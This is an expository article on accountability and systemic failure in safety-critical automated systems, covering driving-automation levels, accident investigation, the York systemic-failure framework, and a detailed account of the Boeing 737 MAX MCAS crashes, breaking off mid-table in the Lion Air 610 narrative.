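# Systemic Failure in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Accountability, Governance and Human-Machine Authority

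## Basic terms: autonomy, systemic failure and accident investigation

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. This includes aircraft flight controls, railway signals and car brakes, but not a payroll program, even if its failure would be expensive. Software now does part of the work in many of these systems, and in some road vehicles it does all of the driving. When such a machine crashes, investigators sometimes find no broken part. The software may have done what its designers intended, while the driver expected it to do more, the company assumed that the driver was watching, and the regulator assumed that the company had checked. Engineers call this a systemic failure, and it is often hard to decide who should be held accountable for it.

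No safety-critical autonomous system is free of risk. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a University of York study for a Royal Academy of Engineering programme, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Civil aviation sets a numerical limit of one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Other fields often grade risk qualitatively instead.

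### What "autonomous" covers

People apply the word "autonomous" to very different machines, from an autopilot that holds a set altitude while two pilots sit at the controls to a taxi with nobody inside. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's reference vocabulary, avoids the word. Some people use it only for cars that can drive anywhere, while others use it for any car with some automation. It also doesn't indicate whether a vehicle depends on outside help, for instance over a data link. "Automated" means only that a device does work a person would otherwise do.

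SAE International sorts driving features into six levels, according to how they divide the driving between person and machine. The levels apply only to road vehicles.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver |
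| 2: partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | System | A person who must stay ready |
| 4: high driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5: full driving automation | Does all the driving, wherever a typical driver could | System | System |

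The driver's role changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself down a motorway for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. *Levels of Automation*, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, summarises the role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 that person may stop watching the road but has to respond when the system prompts them to take over, and also has to notice an obvious mechanical fault such as a broken suspension. At Level 4 the person can sleep, because the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.

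A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it is designed to work. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 or Level 4 feature must monitor those limits and operate only within them. A Level 2 feature also has limits, but its definition does not require the manufacturer to enforce them.

The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's automation level, which records what the designers intended. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could verify the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person who must take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a safety operator sits behind the wheel to watch the vehicle and intervene. The level therefore does not establish who is supposed to be watching in a test car. It also does not determine who is legally liable or whether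 the car is safe.

### Component failure and systemic failure

McDermid and colleagues give an example of a failure that is *not* systemic. An aircraft's tyre bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized and stopped the wheel from turning. One part is faulty, and a sound brake would have prevented the accident.

In an invented case, a car has lane-keeping software that meets its specification, which covers motorways with clear markings. Its navigation unit also meets its specification, but nobody thought to require it to signal the lane-keeping software when the motorway ends. As designed, an alarm sounds if the driver's hands are off the wheel for fifteen seconds. One evening the motorway ends, and the car continues onto an ordinary road and follows a faded line towards a junction. After an uneventful hour, the driver took her hands off the wheel ten seconds ago, so the alarm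 has not sounded, and she looks up too late. An engineer who tested every part of the car afterwards could find that each one met its specification.

That is a systemic failure because the danger comes from how the parts, the people and the organisations interact. Some of the usual safety methods also fail to detect it. Safety engineers traditionally go through a system function by function and ask whether each could be missing when needed, happen when unwanted, or produce a wrong value. In the invented car, no function fails its specification in any of those ways. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a simulation with real operators might expose problems that an analysis of the parts would miss.

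Whether a failure counts as a component failure or a systemic one depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, so the distinction is less clear than in the two examples. In 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that trims the tail, which seems to be a component failure like the seized brake. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the investigators also found maintenance practices and documents that could let such a mistake go unnoticed. The crash is a component failure if the system is only the aeroplane, but it starts to look systemic if the system includes the people who maintain it.

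If that reasoning is taken far enough, every accident counts as systemic and the word is no longer useful as an explanation. A workable test is whether replacing the faulty part with a sound one would have removed the danger. It would have for the Otter, at least on that flight, but the invented car has no faulty part to replace.

### Responsibility, accountability and authority

Once the cause lies between people and organisations, it matters what each of them owed and what each could do. McDermid and colleagues separate three ideas that everyday speech runs together:

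- **Responsibility** is a duty to ensure that actions are taken or avoided so as to reduce risk.
- **Accountability** is being required or expected to justify actions and decisions.
- **Authority** is the power or right to make decisions and have them take effect.

Normally, the same person should hold all three, but in the following invented case nobody does. An airport runs an automated shuttle bus between its terminals. The attendant on board has a stop button, and her contract obliges her to stop the bus if anyone steps into its path. After complaints about passengers falling over, an engineer at the bus's supplier set the software to ignore the button above 20 km/h. Above that speed, the attendant has responsibility without authority.

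The engineer has the authority to change the speed setting whenever he likes, but his job carries no duty towards pedestrians and nobody asks him to explain himself. The airport's operations director is accountable because she has to answer the regulator's questions about the bus, yet she has never heard of the speed setting and the supply contract would not let her change it. A senior manager usually carries some responsibility for what her subordinates do, but the engineer works for another company.

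McDermid and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires a person to have had relevant control over the action and to have understood it and its likely consequences. If the bus hits someone, neither the attendant, who had no control, nor the director, who had no knowledge, meets both conditions. The engineer comes closest, although he is the only person in the example who does not owe anyone an explanation.

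### How a safety investigation works

Most of what the public learns about accidents like these comes from safety investigators, whose job is only to prevent future accidents. The manual on aircraft accident investigation from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2015), the United Nations' aviation agency, says that prevention is an investigation's sole objective and that any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate. The international rules, known as Annex 13, also require each country to keep its investigators independent of its aviation regulator, as explained in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

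In the United States, the NTSB investigates aircraft accidents and selected crashes on roads, railways and water. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators can take possession of wreckage and compel testimony by subpoena, but they do not set out to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. They may also enlist the companies whose products or staff were involved, since those companies know the equipment best. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent the companies in the investigation.

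A manufacturer helps to gather the evidence about its own product, which raises an obvious worry about bias. To limit this risk, companies take no part in the analysis. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that they check the factual reports for accuracy and may then submit their own view of the cause, which goes into a public file. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the final wording (NTSB, 2024). This arrangement keeps companies away from the conclusions but does less to prevent them from steering investigators towards some facts and away from others. The board can, however, expel a participant that withholds information.

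The members vote on a *probable cause*, and the report may list *contributing factors* as well. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Neither term implies fault.

These definitions overlap. Removing almost any cause would make the accident less likely, so most causes would also qualify as contributing factors, and choosing between the two headings is partly a matter of judgement. The pilots' federation IFALPA argues in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only one journalists read, and that it makes a complicated event look like a few easily avoided mistakes. It wants investigators to write only of contributing factors. Investigators in several countries,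 including Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, already avoid the word "cause". Pilots have an interest in this change, since their last actions are often labelled the cause, but the point seems right. When the NTSB lists a driver's inattention under probable cause and a company's failings under contributing factors, that ordering does not measure how much each mattered.

The board also issues nonbinding safety recommendations. In his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019), then the board's chairman, stressed that the NTSB is not a regulator and does not write operating standards or certify equipment. However, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department. The Secretary may refuse a recommendation if the reply gives reasons. Both the recommendation and the reply are public.

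The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025 and closed 67 as acceptably carried out and 9 as not. Those figures do not give a success rate, because a recommendation usually stays open for several years and the board counts closures separately for each recipient. Responses to individual recommendations have varied. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the Secretary of Transportation acted at once on the board's urgent recommendations about the airspace, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The board made 50 more recommendations in its final report. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the gaps, as WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reported. One of the measures at issue was a receiver that warns pilots of nearby aircraft,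 which the board had urged repeatedly over two decades. The aviation regulator had still not required it when Homendy testified to the Senate about the collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

### Defect investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits

The same crash can also set off three other kinds of proceeding, each with its own question.

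In a *defect investigation*, a regulator asks whether a product is unsafe. NHTSA does this for cars in the United States, and if it establishes a safety-related defect, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles. The NTSB has no such power, but NHTSA's inquiry is narrower. A defect is a property of a vehicle or its equipment, so the inquiry does not cover a careless employer or a lax state licensing office. Defect investigations also tend to come late. Sumwalt complained that NHTSA had declined to check in advance whether manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to suitable roads, and had instead proposed to act if it saw a trend of defects.

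In a *criminal case*, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company committed an offence. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency's inquiry normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but the police or the FBI take the lead if the event turns out to be a criminal act. A decision not to prosecute means only that the prosecutor did not expect to prove, or chose not to pursue, that charge against that defendant. An NTSB report can still list at length the failings of a company that was not prosecuted.

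In a *civil suit*, injured people or their families seek money. They generally need to show only that the defendant's liability is more likely than not, and many cases settle without any finding. U.S. Code section 1154(b) bars every part of an NTSB board report, including its conclusions, from evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. No statute prevents a court from admitting the investigators' separate factual reports, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. Litigants can get this distinction wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a Washington State helicopter case in which one side argued that facts from an NTSB investigation are admissible, but the judge excluded the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

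## The Royal Academy of Engineering framework

A safety board, a regulator and a court can each describe the same crash in their own terms, which makes crashes hard to compare. Engineers share standard categories for the failure of a single part, but McDermid and colleagues knew of none for systemic failures. They proposed eight and placed them in a wider framework that covers how such failures arise and what might stop them.

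The study came out of Engineering X, an international collaboration founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. In 2019 Engineering X launched a £5 million, five-year programme on the safety of complex infrastructure, and that December it commissioned the York team of John McDermid, Simon Burton, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver. They drew on accidents in several industries, a workshop with 24 invited specialists, an online questionnaire and their own experience. According to the report, its views are those of the York team, not of Engineering X. Kemp (2020) recounts in *Safer Complex Systems workshop 2020* that a panel of 30 experts reviewed the first draft, but the university repository lists the York report as not refereed.

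A system is complex, in the technical sense used here, if knowing its parts and their interactions is not enough to predict everything it does. Motorway traffic, for instance, can suddenly turn into stop-start waves without any obvious change in conditions. Some complex systems, such as aircraft, have a designer who oversees the whole. Others are ad hoc. *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (McDermid, Garnett and colleagues, 2021) describes these as arising from unplanned interactions between independently conceived systems. A road shared by human drivers, automated cars and electronic signs is partly ad hoc, and no single organisation is responsible for making the whole road safe.

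### Three layers and six elements

McDermid and colleagues divide a system into three layers. The governance layer consists of the laws, regulators and standards that determine what may be deployed and on what conditions. The management layer consists of the organisations that design, test, operate and maintain the system, and how they handle risk. The task and technical layer consists of the machine and the work people do with it. The arrangement was inspired by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's six-level model, and Nancy Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control has a similar hierarchy.

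Machine learning causes difficulties at every layer. A vision system might rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, then rate the same object in the next, almost identical frame as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. Managers therefore have to state the conditions in which such a system is safe and keep checking that people use it only in those conditions. For lawmakers, the problem is that authority over a decision may pass to software whose reasoning is hard to explain, making it unclear who should answer for the result.

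The framework has six elements, each of which can occur at any layer. Three of them form a chain:

- **Causes of complexity**, such as rapid technological change or a long supply chain, make a system hard to understand and predict.
- **Consequences of complexity** follow from these. Regulations may lag behind the technology, for example, or one party may pass a risk to another without either of them noticing.
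- **Systemic failures** occur if nobody manages the consequences.

The remaining elements make the chain more or less likely to run its course:

- **Design-time controls**, such as simulation and independent assessment, reduce the causes or make the consequences less likely.
- **Operation-time controls**, such as monitoring, human oversight and emergency rehearsals, keep the consequences from becoming failures, or limit the harm if they do.
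- **Exacerbating factors** amplify the causes or weaken the controls. A company that relies on casual workers, for instance, finds it harder to build a safety culture and to learn from experience.

This chain can be applied to the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod was an old design that nobody fully understood by the time its safety case was written. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. McDermid and colleagues class this cause as *path dependency*, meaning that a system's history constrains it. They identify the consequence as a conflict of objectives, in which commercial aims overrode safety. The systemic failure was inadequate regulatory control. The safety case rested on the assumption that an aircraft with so many years of service must be safe, when it should have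 been a search for risks. It isn't obvious how an old design leads to a commercial conflict, and McDermid and colleagues concede that the links between elements are subtler than simple cause and effect.

The framework puts more weight on operation-time controls than safety engineers traditionally have. Designers can make a system *robust*, which in the framework means able to cope with foreseen events. Complex systems also produce unforeseen events, and coping with those takes *resilience*, which depends heavily on what people do once the system is running. An ad hoc system never had a design stage, so operation-time controls are the only kind available. Human oversight is one of these controls, but the framework warns that it does not work in every situation.

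### The eight systemic failures

McDermid and colleagues consider this list the most novel part of the framework and the part most likely to change.

| Layer | Systemic failure | Definition | Example the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Inappropriate deployment decision | An unsafe or unhelpful system goes into use, or a beneficial one stays out of use because society or key people are not ready for it | Slow acceptance of medical AI, where clinicians remain responsible for results they have little power to inspect or control |
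| Governance | Inadequate regulatory control | Regulators allow an unsafe design to enter service or stay in it | The Nimrod safety case |
| Management | Accountability mismatch | The law provides no way to hold to account any of those responsible for the system's design and operation | The aftermath of a fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona |
| Management | Inequitable risk distribution | The system's design or operation shares the risks unfairly between groups | The impact of COVID-19 on ethnic minorities and poorer people |
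| Management | Unanticipated risks | The system creates dangers that its developers did not foresee | The cladding that contributed to the Grenfell Tower fire in London |
| Task and technical | Model mismatch | The machine's picture of the situation differs dangerously from that of its operators, its designers or other systems | An Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw, where the software judged that the aircraft was still flying and held back the ground brakes for about ten seconds |
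| Task and technical | Authority mismatch | A person is responsible for safety, but the system's design denies them the power to secure it | Boeing 737 MAX pilots with limited power over software that pushed the nose down |
| Task and technical | Decision mismatch | A decision that fits the available data is unsafe once the wider context is known | The treatment of a patient with sepsis in an Irish hospital |

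The airport shuttle described earlier, whose attendant has a stop button that does nothing above 20 km/h, has a clear authority mismatch. The car that follows a faded line off the end of the motorway has a model mismatch, because its lane-keeping software still treats the road as a motorway. McDermid and colleagues suggest three ways a machine's model can go wrong. It may leave out information needed for a safe decision, as in that car. It may lag so far behind events that a decision is already unsafe when the machine acts on it. Or it may conflict with the model that an operator or another machine is using, as in Warsaw.

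Some mismatch is always present, since every sensor takes time to report and every model leaves things out. The framework therefore counts only mismatches large enough to matter for safety. That threshold is easy to apply after a crash, but an engineer reviewing a design has no crash to judge by, and the framework gives no measure of how large a mismatch is too large.

The categories also overlap. If a regulator approves an unsafe car, an analyst could classify the approval as an inappropriate deployment decision or as inadequate regulatory control, and could add unanticipated risks if the manufacturer had also missed the danger. The overlap does little harm when describing a single accident, but it would matter a good deal when counting how often each failure occurs.

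### Smart motorways

On a smart motorway, electronic signs change the speed limit and can open the hard shoulder, normally the emergency lane, to traffic. A driver who breaks down may then have no empty lane to stop in, so the road needs refuges, which are short lay-bys beside the carriageway.

According to McDermid and colleagues, the original British safety case relied on a trial on a stretch of the M42, with refuges every 500 metres and a reduced speed limit on the hard shoulder. Journey reliability there improved by 22% and accidents causing injury fell by half. The later rollout allowed refuges 1.6 kilometres apart and the usual motorway limit of 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). Parts of the network also lacked equipment to detect stopped vehicles. At 113 km/h a car covers 500 metres in about 16 seconds but needs about 51 seconds to cover 1.6 kilometres, so a driver with a failing engine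 had much further to coast. McDermid and colleagues report a significant rise in accidents on the affected stretches but give no figures for it. They say the government responded by reviewing the scheme.

They trace the problem through all three layers:

- At the governance layer, no independent regulator was responsible for the safety of the road network, and planners overlooked how the scheme depended on other services, such as the police and vehicle recovery.
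- At the management layer, nobody worked out properly what the changes did to the original safety case.
- At the task and technical layer, drivers who were new to the system misread or ignored the signs that closed lanes.

Cost pressure made matters worse. The authors acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, because they had little information about how the decisions were made.

The comparison between the trial and the rollout depends less on conjecture than the rest of their account. The M42 results could be accurate and still be weak evidence about a road with a higher speed limit and a third as many refuges. The risk could rise without any sign or refuge malfunctioning. Somebody had to notice that the evidence no longer matched the road, and apparently nobody did, or nobody with the authority to act on it.

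The diagram for this case does not use the framework's own eight labels. It lists "system deployed without key safety measures" as a systemic failure, which resembles an inappropriate deployment decision. It also lists fatal accidents involving stopped traffic, which are a harm caused by failure, not a kind of failure.

### The 2014 air traffic control outage

McDermid and colleagues include one case in which the controls worked. At 2.44 pm on 12 December 2014, a computer system failed at NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. Controllers used the system to manage high-level traffic over England and Wales. The fault had gone unnoticed since the 1990s in a program of more than two million lines. The backup failed in the same way because the system stored its inputs and replayed them.

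Controllers limited the traffic entering their airspace and used manual methods to keep aircraft apart. Eleven minutes after the failure, all departures from London airports stopped. Five minutes later, so did flights from other European airports that would have crossed the affected area. The computer came back at 3.49 pm without its backup, and controllers began to ease the restrictions six minutes later. The engineers did not think they understood the cause until about 7 pm, and the last restriction ended at 8.30 pm. Some passengers faced disruption the next day, but there were no recorded safety incidents in the affected airspace.

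Preparation explains much of this. NATS had written fallback checklists for every type of failure it anticipated, and its staff practised them periodically. The software supplier's engineers had secure, real-time access to the system's logs. The timing also helped, because experienced controllers and technical experts were on site and some of the supplier's engineers were in the United States, where it was the middle of the working day.

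Under the framework's definition, a software bug is not a systemic failure, although it can trigger one. The systemic failure here would have been losing the ability to manage the traffic safely, which the framework lists as successfully avoided. The case illustrates resilience well, since nobody had foreseen this bug and the controllers did not need to understand it to respond.

The same approach will not work everywhere. Controllers could reduce their own workload by keeping aircraft on the ground, and they had several minutes to do it. A driver whose car hands back control just before a junction can't reduce the traffic and may have only a few seconds.

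### Criticisms and attempts at validation

McDermid and colleagues call the framework an initial version and expect it to develop through three stages. It is currently *descriptive*, meaning that people can use it to describe a system or classify the causes of an accident. An *analytical* version would help them assess a system before it operates, for instance by predicting who would bear the risks. A *generative* version would produce some of the safety documents automatically. To make the framework analytical, researchers would have to establish which controls work against which causes. The diagrams for the smart motorways and the NATS outage place controls alongside causes without showing that a given control acts on a given cause.

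The list of failures also has a flaw. Accountability mismatch appears twice with the same definition, once as a consequence of complexity and once as a systemic failure. Since consequences are supposed to lead to failures, it would have to lead to itself. The examples suggest that the term covers two different problems. The example of the consequence is a developer that takes no overall responsibility for safety and relies on its contractors to coordinate. The example of the failure is the legal outcome of the Tempe crash. An unclear division of duties exists before an accident and can help cause it, whereas a legal system's inability to hold anyone to account becomes visible only afterwards. That inability could still affect safety if companies take less care because they expect not to be held accountable.

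The framework's developers built it using the examples it is meant to explain, so its fit with those examples is weak evidence for it. For instance, the crashes of Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, were among the initial reasons for developing the framework. Cases that were not used to build it would test it better.

Engineering X put the framework to 131 participants from 20 countries at an online workshop in September 2020. Kemp, who wrote the summary and had also chaired the panel that reviewed the drafts, reports that participants found it very useful but noted that it had been tried on only a few kinds of system. Some of their criticisms conflicted. To some people the language was too complicated, while others thought the framework too simple for real systems. The more specific objections included these:

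- The distinction between causes and consequences is confusing, and in many real cases the information needed to get from one to the other does not exist.
- The framework suits projects with a fairly fixed structure, but many systems change gradually over years, and analysts may not notice that they are still describing the old one.
- It should cover security, including cyber-attacks.
- It concentrates on deaths and injuries. In a humanitarian crisis the harm may be psychological damage or destitution.
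- If a system has several owners, it is unclear which of them should identify the risks and pay to manage them.

Participants also pointed out that the framework does not replace established methods for finding hazards. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) likewise presents it as an additional perspective that can expose gaps in the more detailed analyses.

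Their article also contains the most useful application of the framework, because it concerns a system that was not yet in use. Britain was then considering whether to allow automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. On smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that vehicles must leave it. Burton and colleagues noticed that the draft rules neither mentioned these signs nor required the cars to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the rules and still drive into a closed lane, and it would be unclear who was liable. Human drivers who saw it pass the red X might also behave unpredictably.

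The paper proposed that the specification should cover smart motorways, and that roadside equipment might direct the cars out of the closed lane together. It acknowledged that this connection would create a new danger, since one security weakness could then affect many cars at once. The example shows that the framework can direct attention to a gap between two sets of rules, but not that engineers would have missed the gap without it.

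Burton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the framework was being validated in healthcare and urban air transport. In *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems*, McDermid (2023) still described it as "largely descriptive", with a few examples of use that were "mainly post hoc or to describe situations". He called for refinement and for guidance on how to use it. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems resources* page lists no revised edition.

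A simple way to test the categories would be to give several analysts the same accident reports and see whether they independently chose the same ones. Neither the 2021 article nor McDermid's 2023 slides report such a test. For now, the eight failures are best treated as carefully chosen terms that independent evidence may or may not support.

The wider programme went on to commission 18 case studies in 2020 and four reports on governance in 2022, according to Elliott (2024), who chaired its work on governance. Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies* compared twelve major events and found that organisations typically applied the lessons only within the industry concerned, and often one finding at a time. Engineering X's *Navigating uncertainty in complex systems* describes decision-makers who lack information that someone else in the system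 already has. Engineering X's *Learning from failures in complex systems* sorts practices that might prevent future failures into 18 categories and argues that governance needs both fixed rules and broader principles.

Elliott, a systems engineer and barrister, considers the York framework a useful guide but thinks present regulation is inadequate for complex systems. Safety law often relies on a *duty holder*, a person or organisation that must show it has controlled the risks. Elliott gives the example of an emergency button worn by a frail person. The maker is responsible for the button, but whether help arrives also depends on the electricity supply, the telephone line, the carer's mobile phone and passable roads. There may be nobody accountable for the service as a whole.

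Elliott distinguishes four ways in which governance can fail. People may not recognise that the outcome depends on a system. They may recognise this but not design the system. They may design it but not set up an effective way to govern it. Or the governance they set up may be unable to deal with unplanned behaviour. Elliott's list is more informative than the two governance failures on the York list because each of the four calls for a different remedy.

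In December 2024, 27 participants from nine countries discussed six draft principles for governing complex systems at a roundtable. Engineering X's *Governance of Complex Systems* (2024), which reports on the discussion, does not cite the York framework. One principle called for stronger enforcement and accountability, and for recognition of informal kinds of governance. Some participants thought regulation could adapt to complex systems, while others considered it too blunt a tool. Several groups objected that the principle was "more a challenge than a principle", and were still unsure how to achieve accountability in a complex system.

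## Authority and understanding in aircraft automation accidents

The York team uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its example of an authority mismatch. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Yet two cockpit switches let the pilots cut off the software's control of the tail. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew used them on the same aircraft and landed safely.

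### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains its origin. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines in redesigned casings. Tests and analysis showed that these would affect handling at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules don't allow the controls to become lighter to pull as a stall approaches. Boeing used MCAS to meet this requirement and to make the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

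It acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. An electric motor tilts this whole surface to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves only the elevators, which are hinged flaps along the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators can't compensate.

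MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It worked as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the reading exceeded a threshold, the computer ran the trim motor nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. When the reading fell again, the computer moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot trimmed nose-up with the thumb switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, it started again.

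Lowering the nose normally lowers the sensor's reading and ends the process, but if the sensor is stuck at a high value, the process can continue indefinitely.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. At the rate KNKT gives, a full activation took about nine seconds. The stabiliser can travel only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the stop. Boeing originally set the limit at 0.6 degrees but raised it after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed.

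Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim, but MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped MCAS's trim.

### One sensor and three seconds

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side, although the other sensor's reading was also available on the aircraft.

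This design passed because of how Boeing had graded the hazard. Safety engineers classify a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they must analyse it. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allows a probability of one in 100,000, compared with one in 10 million for a hazardous failure. The grade also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out two formal analyses. One traces the effects of each part's failure, and the other works backwards from the harm to its possible causes. KNKT concluded that the first analysis would have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

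KNKT also argues that a single sensor failed too often to meet the limit for a hazardous failure, but its numbers are less persuasive. It estimates one sensor failure per million hours from a single failure in a young fleet. It also cites 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per ten million hours, which is roughly the limit. The stronger criticism is that nobody had to do the calculation because the failure was graded "major".

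The grade in turn depended on assumptions about pilots. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds by pulling back on the column, and would then trim until they no longer needed to apply force to it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and considered them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to trim out each one.

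Boeing tested some of this in a simulator, but with only 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement rather than the full 2.5. The tests did not include a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and several other alerts.

The flight recorders show that the Lion Air captain pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but MCAS ran for ten seconds before he trimmed. On the second activation he took eight seconds to trim. The crew of the previous flight also began by pulling. Boeing's three-second assumption was therefore right about how quickly pilots would pull but wrong about how they would trim. KNKT's explanation is that the pilots were reacting to a heavy control column, because they did not know that MCAS was the cause.

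### What pilots knew

In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences from the previous model, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that the existing procedure for a *runaway stabiliser* would cover a malfunction. In that procedure the pilot moves two switches to "cutout", which disconnects the trim motor, and then trims with a hand wheel.

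Leaving background functions out of a manual can be sensible, since describing every one may bury what a pilot needs in an emergency, but it works only if pilots can recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser. The stabiliser moves continuously in a typical runaway, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts, stopped when the pilot used the thumb switch and then did nothing for five seconds. The 737 also has an older speed-trim function that turns the trim wheels by itself in ordinary flight, so a moving wheel was not necessarily alarming.

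Most crews also lacked a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the sensors differed by ten degrees or more for ten seconds. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which only about a fifth of airlines had bought. Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

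### Lion Air 610

The faulty part was a second-hand sensor. KNKT found that a repair company in the United States had most likely calibrated it wrongly, so that it read 21 degrees too high. A Lion Air engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, installed it on 28 October to fix an earlier instrument fault. The engineer did not record the installation test readings, and KNKT could not establish that he had done the test properly. Boeing later showed that the test would have revealed an error of this size.

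The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain knew that the sensor was new, compared the instruments and gave control to the first officer, whose display was correct. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat noticed the aircraft diving. After 12 MCAS activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

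In the aircraft's log he noted disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light, but he did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He also filed an electronic safety report, where he did mention that the trim had run in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 6.20 am with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The pilots' displays disagreed about speed and height, and the first officer asked air traffic control for both. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, although they had no way of knowing that. About two minutes later the flaps came up again, with no discussion of it on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed.

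For the next five minutes the captain countered it by trimming nose-up after each activation, about twenty times. Meanwhile the first officer searched the handbook for the airspeed checklist, and controllers, who had heard "flight control problem" but no declaration of an emergency, kept issuing new headings. The captain never told the first officer how much he was trimming. At 6:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over.

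The first officer also trimmed, but for much shorter periods, and KNKT's record of the flight's last minute shows the effect. The stabiliser setting was 5.4 when he took control, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trimmed nose-down for | Setting afterwards | First officer then trimmed nose-up for | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | Not given |
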